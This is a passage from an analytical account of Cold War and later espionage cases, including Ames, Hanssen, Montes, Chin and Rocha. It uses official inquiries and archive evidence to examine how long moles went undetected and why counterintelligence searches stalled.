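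Criminal investigations filled some of the gaps. According to Herbstritt, German prosecutors investigated about 7,000 people for East German espionage in the 1990s. About 3,000 were agents in the West, and the rest were mostly Stasi staff. Prosecutors charged about 500 of the agents. The figure of 3,000 agents active at the end of the 1980s is a separate estimate and may not cover the same people.

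The 500 are about 4% of everyone who had served as an agent in the West. Time limits prevented charges over older cases, so most of the 500 had worked until the end of the 1980s. They are in effect another snapshot, like the 37 Americans of January 1985, and long-serving agents are over-represented among them for the same reason. Their average length of service therefore overstates how long Stasi agents typically served. Arrest lists such as Herbig's usually understate how long spies serve.

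By the late 1990s there were almost no new cases. The federal prosecutor opened investigations against ten people in 1996, nobody in 1997 and one person in 1998, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question in Deutscher Bundestag's *Aufarbeitung der deutsch-deutschen Spionage* (1999). Eight of those eleven cases ended for lack of sufficient evidence. Over the same three years the prosecutor charged 13 people, most of them presumably from earlier investigations, and courts acquitted none of them. These figures exclude cases handled by the states. They also can't show that investigators had found nearly everyone, because with the main archive gone and time limits expiring, new cases would have dwindled even if many agents remained unknown.

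### Melita Norwood and the Mitrokhin archive

The Soviet services, unlike the Stasi, never lost control of their archives, so outsiders know much less about their agents. The closest thing to an opened KGB archive is Vasili Mitrokhin's copies of its files, which exposed Lipka and another agent who had gone undetected for much longer.

Melita Norwood was a secretary at a London metals research association that worked on Britain's atomic bomb project. Soviet intelligence recruited her in the 1930s, and she passed it papers until she retired in the early 1970s. British intelligence had her name from Mitrokhin's material in 1992, but the public learned it only in September 1999, when she was 87. The authorities never prosecuted her.

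Her active duration was about 35 years. Her detection latency was more than fifty years if measured to Mitrokhin's arrival, and more than sixty if measured to the newspaper reports. Nobody on Herbig's list lasted as long. Yet a British database built like the American one, from arrests and convictions, would omit her, and the KGB's files would have been the only evidence that she belonged in it.

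A single case like hers can't show how common such people were. Mitrokhin copied by hand what he could and what he thought important, which made famous or damaging agents more likely to appear than dull ones. He retired in 1984, so his notes don't cover later recruits, and Soviet military intelligence kept its files elsewhere. The notes may also make the KGB's networks look larger than they were, because officers abroad earned credit for recruiting agents and had a reason to describe a talkative acquaintance as one. Researchers need other evidence before they can count a code name in a KGB file, or a card in Rosenholz, as a spy.

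## Official inquiries into Ames and Hanssen: spies inside counterintelligence

Official inquiries are the best evidence of what a mole's colleagues noticed, wrote down or ignored. Opened archives rarely show this, though they can show that a mole existed and how long he kept reporting. Few moles have had inquiries as thorough as those into Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI. The FBI arrested Ames in 1994 and Hanssen in 2001. Both men worked in counterintelligence and had volunteered to sell secrets to Moscow.

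### What the inquiries could see

A team of 12 working for the CIA Inspector General, the agency's internal investigator, interviewed more than 300 people about Ames and gathered over 45,000 pages of documents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) relies heavily on that work and adds closed hearings and an interview with Ames after his arrest. On Hanssen, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) draws on 368,000 pages and more than 200 interviews. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) draws on about 400 interviews. Investigators for both reviews questioned Hanssen, who had agreed to cooperate as part of a plea bargain.

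A spy's own account can change the recorded start of his spying. According to the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, the authorities knew nothing of Hanssen's first period of spying until he told them about it after his arrest. If he had kept quiet, his start date in a database would probably be October 1985, and his latency would be 15 years instead of 21.

Spies also have reasons to distort their accounts. Hanssen said he broke off contact in December 1991 out of guilt. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General doubts this, because he stopped just as the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new mole hunt, which he knew about, was starting. Ames, who passed a polygraph (lie-detector) test the year after he began spying, said he might never have started if he had known the test was coming.

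The more serious weakness of these inquiries is hindsight. Their investigators knew who the mole was before they opened his file, so his drinking and bank deposits looked like clues. People searching at the time had many such clues, and most led to innocent colleagues. In 1988 the CIA investigated another employee of its Soviet division, who had trouble with polygraph tests and was spending far more than a CIA salary would allow. After a year, investigators found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames drank heavily, but the CIA Inspector General points out that spies are so rare, and heavy drinkers so common, that alcohol abuse can't be used to predict espionage.

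The public also sees only part of the findings. The full report on Hanssen runs to 674 pages, and the unclassified summary to 31.

### Ames and the search for him

In September 1983 the CIA made Ames chief of the counterintelligence branch for its Soviet operations, which gave him access to its cases involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. From 1984 he was also allowed to meet Soviet diplomats in Washington and judge whether they might become sources. On 16 April 1985, facing a costly divorce, he walked into the Soviet embassy and left a letter asking for $50,000. On 13 June, unprompted, he handed over five to seven pounds of documents that identified more than ten CIA and FBI sources. He kept spying in Rome from 1986 to 1989 and then back at headquarters, until the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994.

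Ames's detection latency was eight years and ten months. His active duration was slightly shorter, since he last met a handler in November 1993. His identification lag depends on which events count as its start and end. By the end of 1985, the CIA's Soviet division knew it was losing sources whom the one known traitor, Edward Lee Howard, could not have betrayed. The agency set up its first task force on the losses in October 1986. A joint CIA and FBI team was fairly sure of Ames by October 1992, and the FBI began its own investigation of him in 1993. Officials became certain that September, when they found a note to the Russians in his rubbish. The lag was six years from the first task force to the team's near-certainty, or almost eight from the first unexplained losses to proof.

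More than 20 operations collapsed in 1985 and 1986, and the Soviets executed ten of the sources whom Ames had betrayed. But a mole was only one possible explanation. Howard, whom the CIA had trained for Moscow and dismissed in 1983, had begun talking to the KGB a few months before Ames. When the CIA counted its losses in 1988, it concluded that Howard had certainly known about three of 16 compromised sources and might have known about seven more, which left six whose loss he did not explain.

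CIA officers also thought the KGB would never arrest all of a mole's victims at once, because that would reveal the mole's existence. The reasoning was sensible, and Ames's handlers later told him that they regretted the arrests but believed the Soviet leadership had felt it had little choice.

| Period | Who was searching | What slowed the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1985 to September 1986 | Officers of the Soviet division, case by case | A senior reviewer found a separate problem in every lost case |
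| October 1986 to early 1988 | A task force of four, two of them retired officers | Months went on a theory that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy |
| 1988 to early 1991 | A branch of the CIA's new Counterintelligence Center | The reorganisation, other cases, and a single investigator for all of them |
| April 1991 to March 1993 | Two CIA and two FBI officers working together | A lead that a CIA officer had probably invented, and confusion over whether the team was meant to analyse or investigate |
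| March 1993 to February 1994 | An FBI investigative team | It waited for evidence of a meeting with the Russians |

Nobody called off the search, but for long stretches hardly anyone worked on it. The worst delay came after investigators received their best lead in November 1989, when a colleague who knew Ames well told the Counterintelligence Center that he seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000, with no sign of a mortgage, on a salary of less than $70,000. In January 1990 the Treasury reported three large cash transactions.

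The investigator then went on a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his managers sent him abroad on other leads. In August 1990 a defector described a different supposed mole, and that inquiry lasted more than a year before the CIA decided the information was unreliable. The CIA Inspector General estimates that assigning too few people to investigate Ames's finances delayed his identification by at least two years.

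### Why nobody put the warnings together

The CIA had plenty of warnings about Ames, but they were scattered among different offices. After he got drunk at Christmas parties in 1973 and 1974, the Office of Security put memos in his security file, but his supervisors apparently never heard of them. His managers in Mexico City, where he served from 1981 to 1983, knew about his drinking and asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. He had one counselling session, and the medical office had none of the earlier information at the time. Nobody mentioned his drinking to the managers who then gave him his counterintelligence post.

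Ames's security lapses left little record either. He once left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train and apparently received only a spoken reprimand. In Rome, the local security officer raised Ames's drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer there, but nobody recorded this in his files. A subordinate in Rome suspected that Ames was hiding some of his contacts with a Soviet official. She searched the office database and concluded that she was right, but told no senior manager.

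Ames explained the money by saying that his Colombian wife came from a rich family. The colleague who reported him knew the family well enough to say this wasn't true. But in July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá provided reassurance that was false, though not absurd. Relying on very limited information, the officer reported that the family was prominent and had once donated land worth millions.

The events of April 1991 show how the separation worked. Security staff had interviewed Ames's colleagues, one of whom said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. They finished their report on 12 April, the day of his polygraph test, and the examiner didn't have it. Ames showed signs of deception when asked about hidden contacts with foreigners. Four days later he took the test again with a different examiner and passed. The first examiner noted that he didn't think Ames was a spy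 but was not completely convinced, because of the money. The security officer who assessed the report saw no counterintelligence problem in it, and the mole hunters became less suspicious of Ames than before the test.

Some of this was ordinary reluctance to criticize a colleague in writing. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes a directorate that treated its officers as members of a club and tolerated serious misconduct. The division of work also mattered, because one office handled background checks and polygraph tests while another handled suspected moles. The mole hunters had sent the first office a memo about Ames's money in December 1990, but they wanted his polygraph test to look routine and did not make sure that the examiners knew everything the mole hunters did.

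The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) describes a simpler way investigators could have found Ames. Only about 40 CIA employees had access to all the sources lost in 1985 and 1986, and investigators could have checked each of them for unreported meetings with Soviets and for sudden wealth. Ames usually deposited large amounts of cash the business day after lunch with a Soviet diplomat. Records of both existed by 1987 or 1988, but nobody asked for the bank records until the summer of 1992.

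This argument relies less on hindsight than most criticisms of the CIA do, because the method would have treated everyone with access alike and did not require knowing that Ames drank. The FBI arrested Ames 20 months after the CIA wrote to his banks in June 1992. If the same steps had begun in January 1988 and gone at the same pace, the FBI would have arrested him in about September 1989, and he would have gone undetected for about four and a half years. This rough estimate suggests that about half of his time undetected came from how the CIA and FBI handled the search.

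### Hanssen's three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. He first sold secrets to the GRU in November 1979 and stopped in the spring of 1981, when his wife found him reading a message from the GRU. In October 1985 he volunteered to the KGB without giving his name. He handed over thousands of pages, including the identities of American sources and plans for nuclear war, and stopped again in December 1991. He resumed in 1999, and the FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

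Hanssen went undetected for 21 years and three months, more than twice as long as Ames. But his three periods of spying add up to only about nine years, nearly the same as Ames's total. Most of the difference comes from years when Hanssen wasn't passing secrets.

The FBI's first sign of Hanssen's spying came in late 1986, when it learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most valuable KGB sources. It did not have the right name until late 2000, an identification lag of 14 years. But Ames had also betrayed both sources, so their loss did not clearly point to a second mole. Ames drew attention away from Hanssen, as Howard had earlier drawn it away from Ames. Measured from Ames's arrest in 1994, after which the FBI was looking for someone else who could explain the remaining losses, the lag is between six and seven years.

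The FBI made very few checks on its own staff. It reinvestigated Hanssen's background once in 25 years, in 1996. The investigators didn't interview him or see his personnel file, security file or credit reports, and they spoke mainly to people he had suggested. The FBI later admitted that the reinvestigation had raised several warning signs that nobody resolved. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked for a detailed statement of his finances. He put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

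Hanssen's security violations were serious and frequent. In 1987 he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning. Colleagues informally tried to limit what he saw, but nobody opened a formal case. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers, then grew nervous and told his managers he had done it to demonstrate poor security. They accepted this explanation. While he was working at the State Department, technicians found a password-breaking program on his computer, and he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. None of his violations appeared in his personnel or security file.

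The FBI also ignored a warning from one of its own agents. In August 1990 Mark Wauck, Hanssen's brother-in-law, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicious incidents to his supervisor in Chicago, who took no action. Wauck and the supervisor later remembered the conversation very differently. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concludes that Wauck said enough to justify some follow-up, but the FBI had no rule requiring the supervisor to pass the report on and no office to collect such reports.

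Ames's case makes it less certain that Hanssen went undetected because of the missing checks. The CIA did test and reinvestigate its staff, and Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. Hanssen later suggested that a serious risk of detection would have made him stop or never start, so a test might have deterred him, but there is less reason to think it would have caught him.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that Hanssen was not a "master spy". He had used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB and had suggested his best friend as a possible recruit. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage, said he was an FBI agent, and tried to give him secret papers. The officer refused them, and the Russian government protested to Washington. The FBI opened an investigation but didn't identify Hanssen.

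Hanssen went undetected despite these mistakes partly because the FBI wasn't looking at its own people. When it lost its two KGB sources, it set up a task force, which found that as many as 250 employees in the Washington field office alone probably knew about them. That was too many to investigate easily, so the task force investigated none of them. It nevertheless reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In 1993 the joint team that found Ames listed about 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases but made no similar list for the FBI.

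In the later search, the FBI pursued an innocent CIA officer and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General attributes this to the FBI's reluctance to treat itself as a possible source of the leak unless a lead named a particular employee. Poor record-keeping made it easier for the FBI to remain reluctant, because an inquiry that starts with everyone who had access to the leaked information needs a reliable list of those people.

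### How a counterintelligence post protects a mole

A counterintelligence post gives a mole an innocent reason to meet the other side. The FBI caught many people who volunteered to spy for the Soviets by watching the Soviet embassy. It knew that Ames was meeting a Soviet diplomat, and it eventually counted more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986. But the CIA had approved these contacts, so the FBI assumed that Ames was trying to recruit the diplomat. It asked two or three times for the missing reports on the meetings, then dropped the matter. A clerk would probably have had to explain such regular lunches with a Soviet official.

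A mole in such a post may also be able to follow the investigation meant to find him. Hanssen followed the inquiry into his 1993 approach to the GRU on the FBI's computers. In his last period of spying, he searched the FBI's case system for his name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system recorded these searches, but the FBI checked the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and nobody had made one. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's search for a mole, who was in fact Hanssen, and within a day he had the name of the CIA officer the FBI suspected. The discovery helped persuade him to start spying again, because he wanted to warn the Russians about the case.

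Counterintelligence officers are also among the first to hear what a defector knows. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected in August 1985, and what he told the CIA soon identified Howard. Ames was one of the three CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko. He met Yurchenko 20 times, sometimes alone, and passed everything on to the KGB. There is no sign that Yurchenko knew about Ames, but if he had, he might have told Ames himself.

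The most damaging way a mole can protect himself is to betray people who could expose him. Ames admitted that he gave the KGB the names of CIA sources partly because some of them might learn about him and tell the Americans. Hanssen wrote to the KGB in 1985 that three of its officers were working for the Americans, and he listed them as risks to his own security. He had named another source to the GRU years earlier for the same reason. If sources inside the foreign intelligence service expose about two-thirds of the spies who manage to pass information, a mole who can betray those sources can eliminate the most likely way of being caught. Kim Philby of MI6 and the West German officer Heinz Felfe also worked in counterintelligence and had similar opportunities.

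The KGB used Ames's information to mislead the people searching for its mole. It knew which Soviets were secretly working for the CIA, so it fed some of them false explanations for the earlier arrests, which they passed on in good faith. It used other sources, whom it had already arrested, to make the CIA and FBI believe those sources were still safe. In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA information suggesting that five of the cases had failed because of careless work, and CIA analysts spent much of the next two years deciding whether to believe it.

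Even the suspicion that a mole is close by slows a search. The CIA kept its team small partly so that a mole would not hear of it, and the team's leader resisted adding people she did not consider qualified. In the autumn of 1990 the investigators wanted Ames to take a polygraph test, but waited until his routine test was due the following spring to avoid alarming him. Senior managers in the Soviet division later said they had not pressed the investigators harder because they were suspects themselves. The CIA Inspector General rejected that as an excuse and pointed out that another senior officer could have taken charge.

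A mole inside counterintelligence is better able to survive a search, but is also more likely to cause one by betraying sources. The CIA and FBI realized from the arrests of their sources that something was wrong, and without those losses they would have had no reason to start the search that found Ames. Melita Norwood, the secretary who passed papers from Britain's atomic bomb project to Moscow, exposed no network of British agents and set off no comparable hunt.

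The protection of working in counterintelligence can end when the mole changes jobs. Ames moved to counternarcotics in December 1991 and complained to his handlers about his lack of access. On 9 March 1993 he wrote to them that he had seen no sign that he was under suspicion. That same month the FBI formed the team that later arrested him.

### Shorter cases and the source who named Hanssen

Ames and Hanssen are a poor sample for judging how much a counterintelligence post helps a mole avoid detection. Their cases led to major inquiries because they spied for so long and did so much harm. A counterintelligence officer caught after a month would not have prompted one. Three other Americans who worked for Moscow in the same years provide a rough comparison.

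| Spy | Post | Began | Exposure | Time undetected | What led to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edward Lee Howard | Former CIA trainee | About January 1985 | Fled in September 1985 | About 8 months | A KGB defector |
| Harold Nicholson | CIA operations officer and instructor | June 1994 | Arrest in November 1996 | 2 years 5 months | Polygraph tests |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA, partly in counterintelligence | April 1985 | Arrest in February 1994 | 8 years 10 months | Access lists and bank records |
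| Earl Pitts | FBI, at first in counterintelligence | July 1987 | Arrest in December 1996 | 9 years 5 months | His former Soviet contact |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI, mostly in counterintelligence | November 1979 | Arrest in February 2001 | 21 years 3 months | A paid Russian source |

The three with counterintelligence experience lasted longest, which fits the argument, but other things could explain that. Howard was unlucky that a KGB officer who had seen cables about him defected within months. Nicholson began spying just after Ames's arrest, when the CIA was looking much harder at polygraph results and finances, so he might not have lasted much longer even in a counterintelligence post.

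Pitts spied for less time than Ames, but he went undetected for several years after he stopped. He was working on Soviet counterintelligence in the FBI's New York office when he volunteered, and he passed information for about five years, until 1992. The FBI found him about eight years after he started, when the Soviet diplomat who had introduced him to the KGB told them about him. Agents then posed as his Russian handlers for 16 months to collect evidence before his arrest.

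Pitts could have betrayed any FBI source he knew about, but the one who exposed him did not become a source until later. Any counterintelligence mole can betray people who are informing on his sponsor today, but he can't betray someone who starts informing ten years later unless he is still well placed to hear about it.

The FBI identified Hanssen after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for the KGB's file on its mole. Press accounts put the price at about $7 million. Hanssen had never told the KGB who he was, but the file contained a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints. He had searched the FBI's case system but did not learn of the danger in time. Late in 2000, the FBI offered him a senior job at headquarters, where agents could watch him more closely, and he took it.

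Hanssen's post protected him for years, and the FBI identified him only with the help of a paid source. By contrast, the inquiries credit Ames's identification mainly to lists and bank records that the Americans could have assembled themselves. In 1987 the CIA and FBI had begun trying to recruit Soviet officers who could explain the 1985 losses, knowing that the price might be high, but the effort had produced little by the time Ames was arrested. The FBI took more than six years after that to identify Hanssen, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later urged it to spend more on recruiting foreign officers who might know about moles.

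## Inquiries into Ana Montes, Larry Wu-tai Chin and Manuel Rocha

In late 2000, Terry Holstad, who ran the Cuba unit at FBI headquarters, told Robert Hanssen, the bureau's liaison officer at the State Department, about a new spy case. The suspect was Ana Montes, the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces foreign military intelligence for the Pentagon. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), Hanssen later denied telling the Russians about the case, but Holstad doesn't believe him. No warning reached Montes, and the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001.

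Montes had no access to the search for her. As far as anyone knows, Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator arrested in 1985, and Manuel Rocha, an American diplomat arrested in 2023, had no access to the searches for them either. None of the three worked in counterintelligence, yet Montes went undetected for nearly 17 years, and Chin and Rocha probably for more than 30. Working in counterintelligence may help a mole avoid detection, but these cases show that a mole can last for many years without it.

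Montes is the only one of the three with a published official inquiry. Investigators for the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) read more than 250,000 pages, interviewed 78 officials and questioned Montes. Congress had told them to model their work on the Ames and Hanssen inquiries, but the Justice Department refused to show them its classified report on Hanssen. Latell noted in *New revelations about Cuban spy Ana Montes* (2014) that the review did not become public until that year. Censors blacked out much of what the FBI knew and when.

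### How the DIA hired a Cuban agent

In the summer of 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department, with a Top Secret clearance and a fierce dislike of American policy in Nicaragua. A fellow student from her master's course at Johns Hopkins University, who was working for Cuban intelligence, introduced her to a Cuban officer. She agreed to help over dinner in New York that December. She visited Cuba secretly in March 1985, applied to the DIA in June and started work there on 30 September. She always insisted that she had chosen the DIA herself, but her own lawyer told prosecutors that the Cubans had picked it and helped with the application.

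The DIA had been growing fast and, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not polygraph applicants. Montes knew this. A polygraph might have kept her from applying, but it is less likely that it would have caught her, since she passed one at the DIA in 1994.

Montes's background check did raise doubts, but it wasn't finished until June 1986, when she had been at work for more than eight months. An official had suggested that she was disloyal because of her views on Nicaragua, and there were concerns about false statements. She was still on probation, so security staff asked the personnel office to consider dismissing her. For months, officials couldn't agree whether they had a security problem or a personnel problem, and nobody took formal action. Dismissal would have ended her access after about a year, although she might then never have been exposed as a spy.

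In 1991, during a routine reinvestigation, Montes admitted that she had lied about past drug use when she applied. Camp (2019) adds in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* that she had also claimed a master's degree that Johns Hopkins was withholding because she owed it money. One telephone call would have revealed this. The DIA's reviewer had some concern about her honesty but thought the deception was too old to act on. Five months later she requested her security file under the Privacy Act, received it, and passed copies to the Cubans.

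### A colleague's suspicion and a stalled search

On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Florida. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to debrief members of a Washington think tank who had just visited Cuba. The day after the shootdown, one of the think tank's representatives told the press that the United States shared the blame. Reg Brown, a DIA counterintelligence analyst, suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated the sequence with help from Montes. He reported her in April, after a compulsory briefing that encouraged staff to come forward.

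Scott Carmichael, a DIA investigator, interviewed Montes on 13 November. She relaxed when she realised that he was asking about the shootdown. Other officials confirmed her account of the debriefing, and Carmichael closed the case. He told Popkin, for *Ana Montes betrayed her country and family for nearly two decades* (2013), that he thought she had been lying and was left with a "nagging doubt". Closing the case was defensible, because he had tested Brown's theory and found nothing to support it. The reinvestigation of Montes that ran from September 1996 to March 1997 is harder to excuse, because it overlapped with Carmichael's inquiry yet recorded no security concerns.

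By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. It knew the agent had high-level access to intelligence on Cuba and had bought a Toshiba laptop to communicate with Havana. Another important lead was a trip to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the military had routinely destroyed the passenger records after six months. Investigators first thought the agent probably worked at the CIA. The Defense Department was also on their list of places to look, but they hadn't got to it.

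SPYSCAPE's *Ana Montes* describes how an NSA analyst, frustrated by the delay, tipped off the DIA in September 2000. Carmichael and a colleague ran the FBI's clues through the DIA's employee databases and got more than a hundred possible matches. Montes was about the twentieth name Carmichael came to, and he remembered the interview.

The FBI took nine weeks to agree. Its lead agent, Steve McCoy, objected that many other federal employees matched the same clues. He had a point, because a hundred matches in one agency don't identify anybody. Camp reports a weaker objection, that Montes didn't look like a typical spy, since 93% of Americans prosecuted for espionage since 1950 had been men. Carmichael's confidence must have come partly from an interview that had officially led nowhere. Credit records later supported him by showing that Montes had applied for credit at a computer shop in 1996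 to buy the same model of Toshiba.

The Department of Defense Inspector General blames interagency rivalry, personal rancour and at least 11 instances of management indifference. It concludes that reluctance to share information let Montes continue spying for "a number of years". The Pentagon was judging a search run mainly by the FBI, but McCoy himself credits Carmichael with breaking the case.

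Montes was arrested 12 months after the DIA got the clues. If the FBI had handed them over in 1998, the same steps would, at a rough estimate, have ended her spying two years earlier. The laptop clue can't be older than the laptop, so even perfect sharing from the day she bought it would have saved only about four years, and she would still have gone undetected for about 13. Poor handling of the search accounts for at most a quarter of her time undetected, compared with roughly half of Ames's.

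### Chin and the problem of his start date

Chin worked for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the CIA office that translated foreign news. The office was obscure and its main products weren't secret, but ProPublica explains that the CIA gave translators access to its secret reports so they could make sense of China's state-controlled press. A week after Chin's arrest, *Bigger Role Laid to Suspected Spy* (Wines, 1985) described him as far more than a low-level translator and reported that his spying might explain the dismal results of American espionage in China.

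He could therefore read more than his modest rank suggested. His rank probably also helps explain why nobody looked at him closely, since people expect a valuable spy to hold an important job. Like Montes, he had a good reason to study exactly the material his sponsor wanted, so his reading would have looked like diligence.

There are at least four versions of when he began:

| Start of spying | Basis | Time to arrest in November 1985 |
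| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1940s | Investigators' belief that Chinese Communists trained and planted him before he joined a US Army office in 1943 | More than 40 years |
| 1949 | The charges at his trial | 36 years |
| About 1952 | The original criminal complaint, and the year he joined the CIA | 33 years |
| 1970 | Chin's own claim about when he first passed classified documents | 15 years |

The earliest version comes from Marcus and Pichirallo, in *Chin Believed Planted in U.S. as Spy*, whose sources were officials familiar with the case. Chin had an obvious reason to admit to as little as possible, and prosecutors had some reason to present the longest conspiracy they could prove. The usual figure of 33 years is only a reasonable middle choice. Hanssen's debriefings after his arrest corrected his start date by six years. Nobody had the chance to do the same with Chin, because he died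 two weeks after a jury convicted him on 7 February 1986, as Murphy (1986) reported in *Spy Larry Chin Dies in Apparent Suicide*.

A Chinese source ended Chin's career. *Spy Reportedly Unmasked by China Defector* (Wines, 1986) identified the source as a senior Chinese intelligence officer who had tipped off the Americans in the autumn of 1985. But according to a press report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education (1985), the FBI's affidavit dates its investigation from December 1983, so a tip in the autumn of 1985 could not have prompted it. The officer may have been informing long before anyone outside knew of his defection, or his information may have confirmed an earlier lead. In either case, the FBI arrested Chin within two years of starting its investigation, after some three decades in which the CIA had apparently suspected nothing.

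### What is known about Rocha

Rocha joined the State Department in 1981. He later worked on Latin America at the White House, served at the American mission in Havana and was ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. The Justice Department charged him in December 2023 with acting as an illegal agent of Cuba. In three meetings with an undercover FBI agent posing as a representative of Cuban intelligence, he had said he had worked for Havana for forty years and called the United States "the enemy". He pleaded guilty in April 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

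The original complaint dated Rocha's work for Cuba from about 1981, but by the time of his plea prosecutors dated it from 1973. He therefore went undetected for either 42 or 50 years. He was a government employee for 21 of those years, and from about 2006 to 2012 he also advised the US military command responsible for Latin America.

The Associated Press (AP) reported in 2024 that the CIA had received a warning about Rocha in 2006. Félix Rodríguez, a retired CIA operative in Miami, said that a defector from the Cuban army had told him Rocha was a spy. Rodríguez thought this was a smear against a fellow anti-communist but passed it on, and he recalled that the CIA was just as sceptical. The AP also reported that, according to a former official, Rocha may have been on a list of possible Cuban agents given to the FBI by 2010.

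These recollections date from after the arrest, when people already knew which tip was right. Defectors do make false accusations, and one such accusation delayed the search for Ames by more than a year. But the 2006 tip deserved a proper inquiry if it was as specific as Rodríguez remembers, because checking a named person is far easier than searching for an unnamed one.

Prosecutors have not said publicly how the FBI came to suspect Rocha or exactly what he gave Cuba. His plea agreement requires him to help assess the damage. The Montes review took nine years to reach the public, so a full account of Rocha may also take years.

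| | Ana Montes | Larry Wu-tai Chin | Manuel Rocha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post | DIA analyst for Cuba | CIA translator | Diplomat and ambassador |
| Motive | Belief | Disputed; he took money | Apparently belief |
| Latency | 16 years 9 months | About 33 years | 42 or 50 years |
| First missed warning | Doubts in the 1986 background check | None known | Tip to the CIA in 2006 |
| What exposed them | FBI clues matched with DIA staff records | A source in Chinese intelligence | Information given to the FBI by 2022, then an undercover agent |

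### Belief, good work and early recruitment

The usual explanation for such long careers is that spies who act from belief don't show sudden wealth. Ames's house and bank deposits gave investigators something to trace. Montes owned one modest flat, and the Department of Defense Inspector General found no credible evidence of payments like those Ames and Hanssen received. The explanation doesn't fit Chin. He said he had only wanted to improve relations between China and the United States, but a jury convicted him of selling secrets, and Murphy reported from the trial that he also faced tax and financial-reporting charges.

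A mole's political beliefs can also be evidence. Many of Montes's colleagues knew her views on Nicaragua and Cuba, and none thought them extreme enough to worry about. Given what they knew, they were probably right, because most of her fellow students and professors had shared her opinion of American policy in Nicaragua and hardly any of them became Cuban agents. When an investigator questioned her loyalty in 1986, she replied, correctly, that she had a constitutional right to criticise her government.

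The American database gives the motive theory little support. According to Herbig, money was a motive for 45% of the spies who began in the 1980s but only 28% of those who began from 1990 onwards, and 68% of the later group were not paid. If being unpaid strongly protected spies, the later group should have lasted longer, and there is no sign that it did. The test is crude, because some of the unpaid spies were caught before anybody could pay them.

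Good performance helped Montes. She won ten special recognitions, and late in 2000 she was about to start a fellowship at the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of American intelligence. The DIA's director had to freeze all staff loans to other agencies to keep her from going without alarming her. Even Carmichael, arguing his case to the FBI, had to remind himself that she was an excellent employee. But a mole can go undetected without a good reputation, as Ames did.

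More tellingly, all three seem to have been working for the other side before they joined the institutions they are known for betraying. This is certain for Montes, but it depends on the 1973 date for Rocha and on the prosecutors' version of events for Chin. Kendall Myers, too, had agreed to spy for Cuba before he became a permanent employee of the State Department. Ames and Hanssen, by contrast, started spying after years at the CIA and FBI.

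Early recruitment matters because of how vetting works. The DIA's first check on an employee covered the previous 10 to 15 years, but each reinvestigation covered only the period since the last one. Someone who changes sides in mid-career may start behaving differently, and a reinvestigation has some chance of detecting the change. Montes was already a Cuban agent when she joined the DIA, so her colleagues had no earlier behavior to compare hers with. The DIA missed its best opportunity to stop her, the hiring check.

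### Cuba and China as lesser targets

On Herbig's list, recruits who worked for Cuba or China tended to last much longer than those who worked for Moscow. The three hand-picked cases in this section can help explain the difference, though they couldn't establish it.

One possibility is that fewer people were looking. The DIA had so few investigators that other matters got little or no attention during the Montes case. But that shows a low priority for catching spies in general, not Cuban spies in particular.

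There is stronger evidence that the United States lacked reliable sources inside the Cuban government. From 1978 to 1987, Cuban intelligence ran double agents who pretended to spy for the United States while working for Havana. The Americans discovered this only when a Cuban intelligence officer defected. During those years, which include the start of Montes's career, Cuba controlled much of what Washington took for inside information, and its double agents would not have reported a Cuban mole. Established spies are most often exposed by sources inside the service that runs them, so the lack of such sources probably protected Montes and Rocha more than their own skill did. But a government that gives an adversary low priority also tends to recruit fewer sources there, so it is hard to separate the effects of low priority and poor sources.

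### Whether three long cases can show causes

Montes, Chin and Rocha, like Ames and Hanssen, are famous because they went undetected for years, so their cases can't show how much any condition lengthens a mole's career. A better test would include spies who were caught quickly. The cases can still rule out some claims. Chin's, for example, shows that a paid spy can last a long time.

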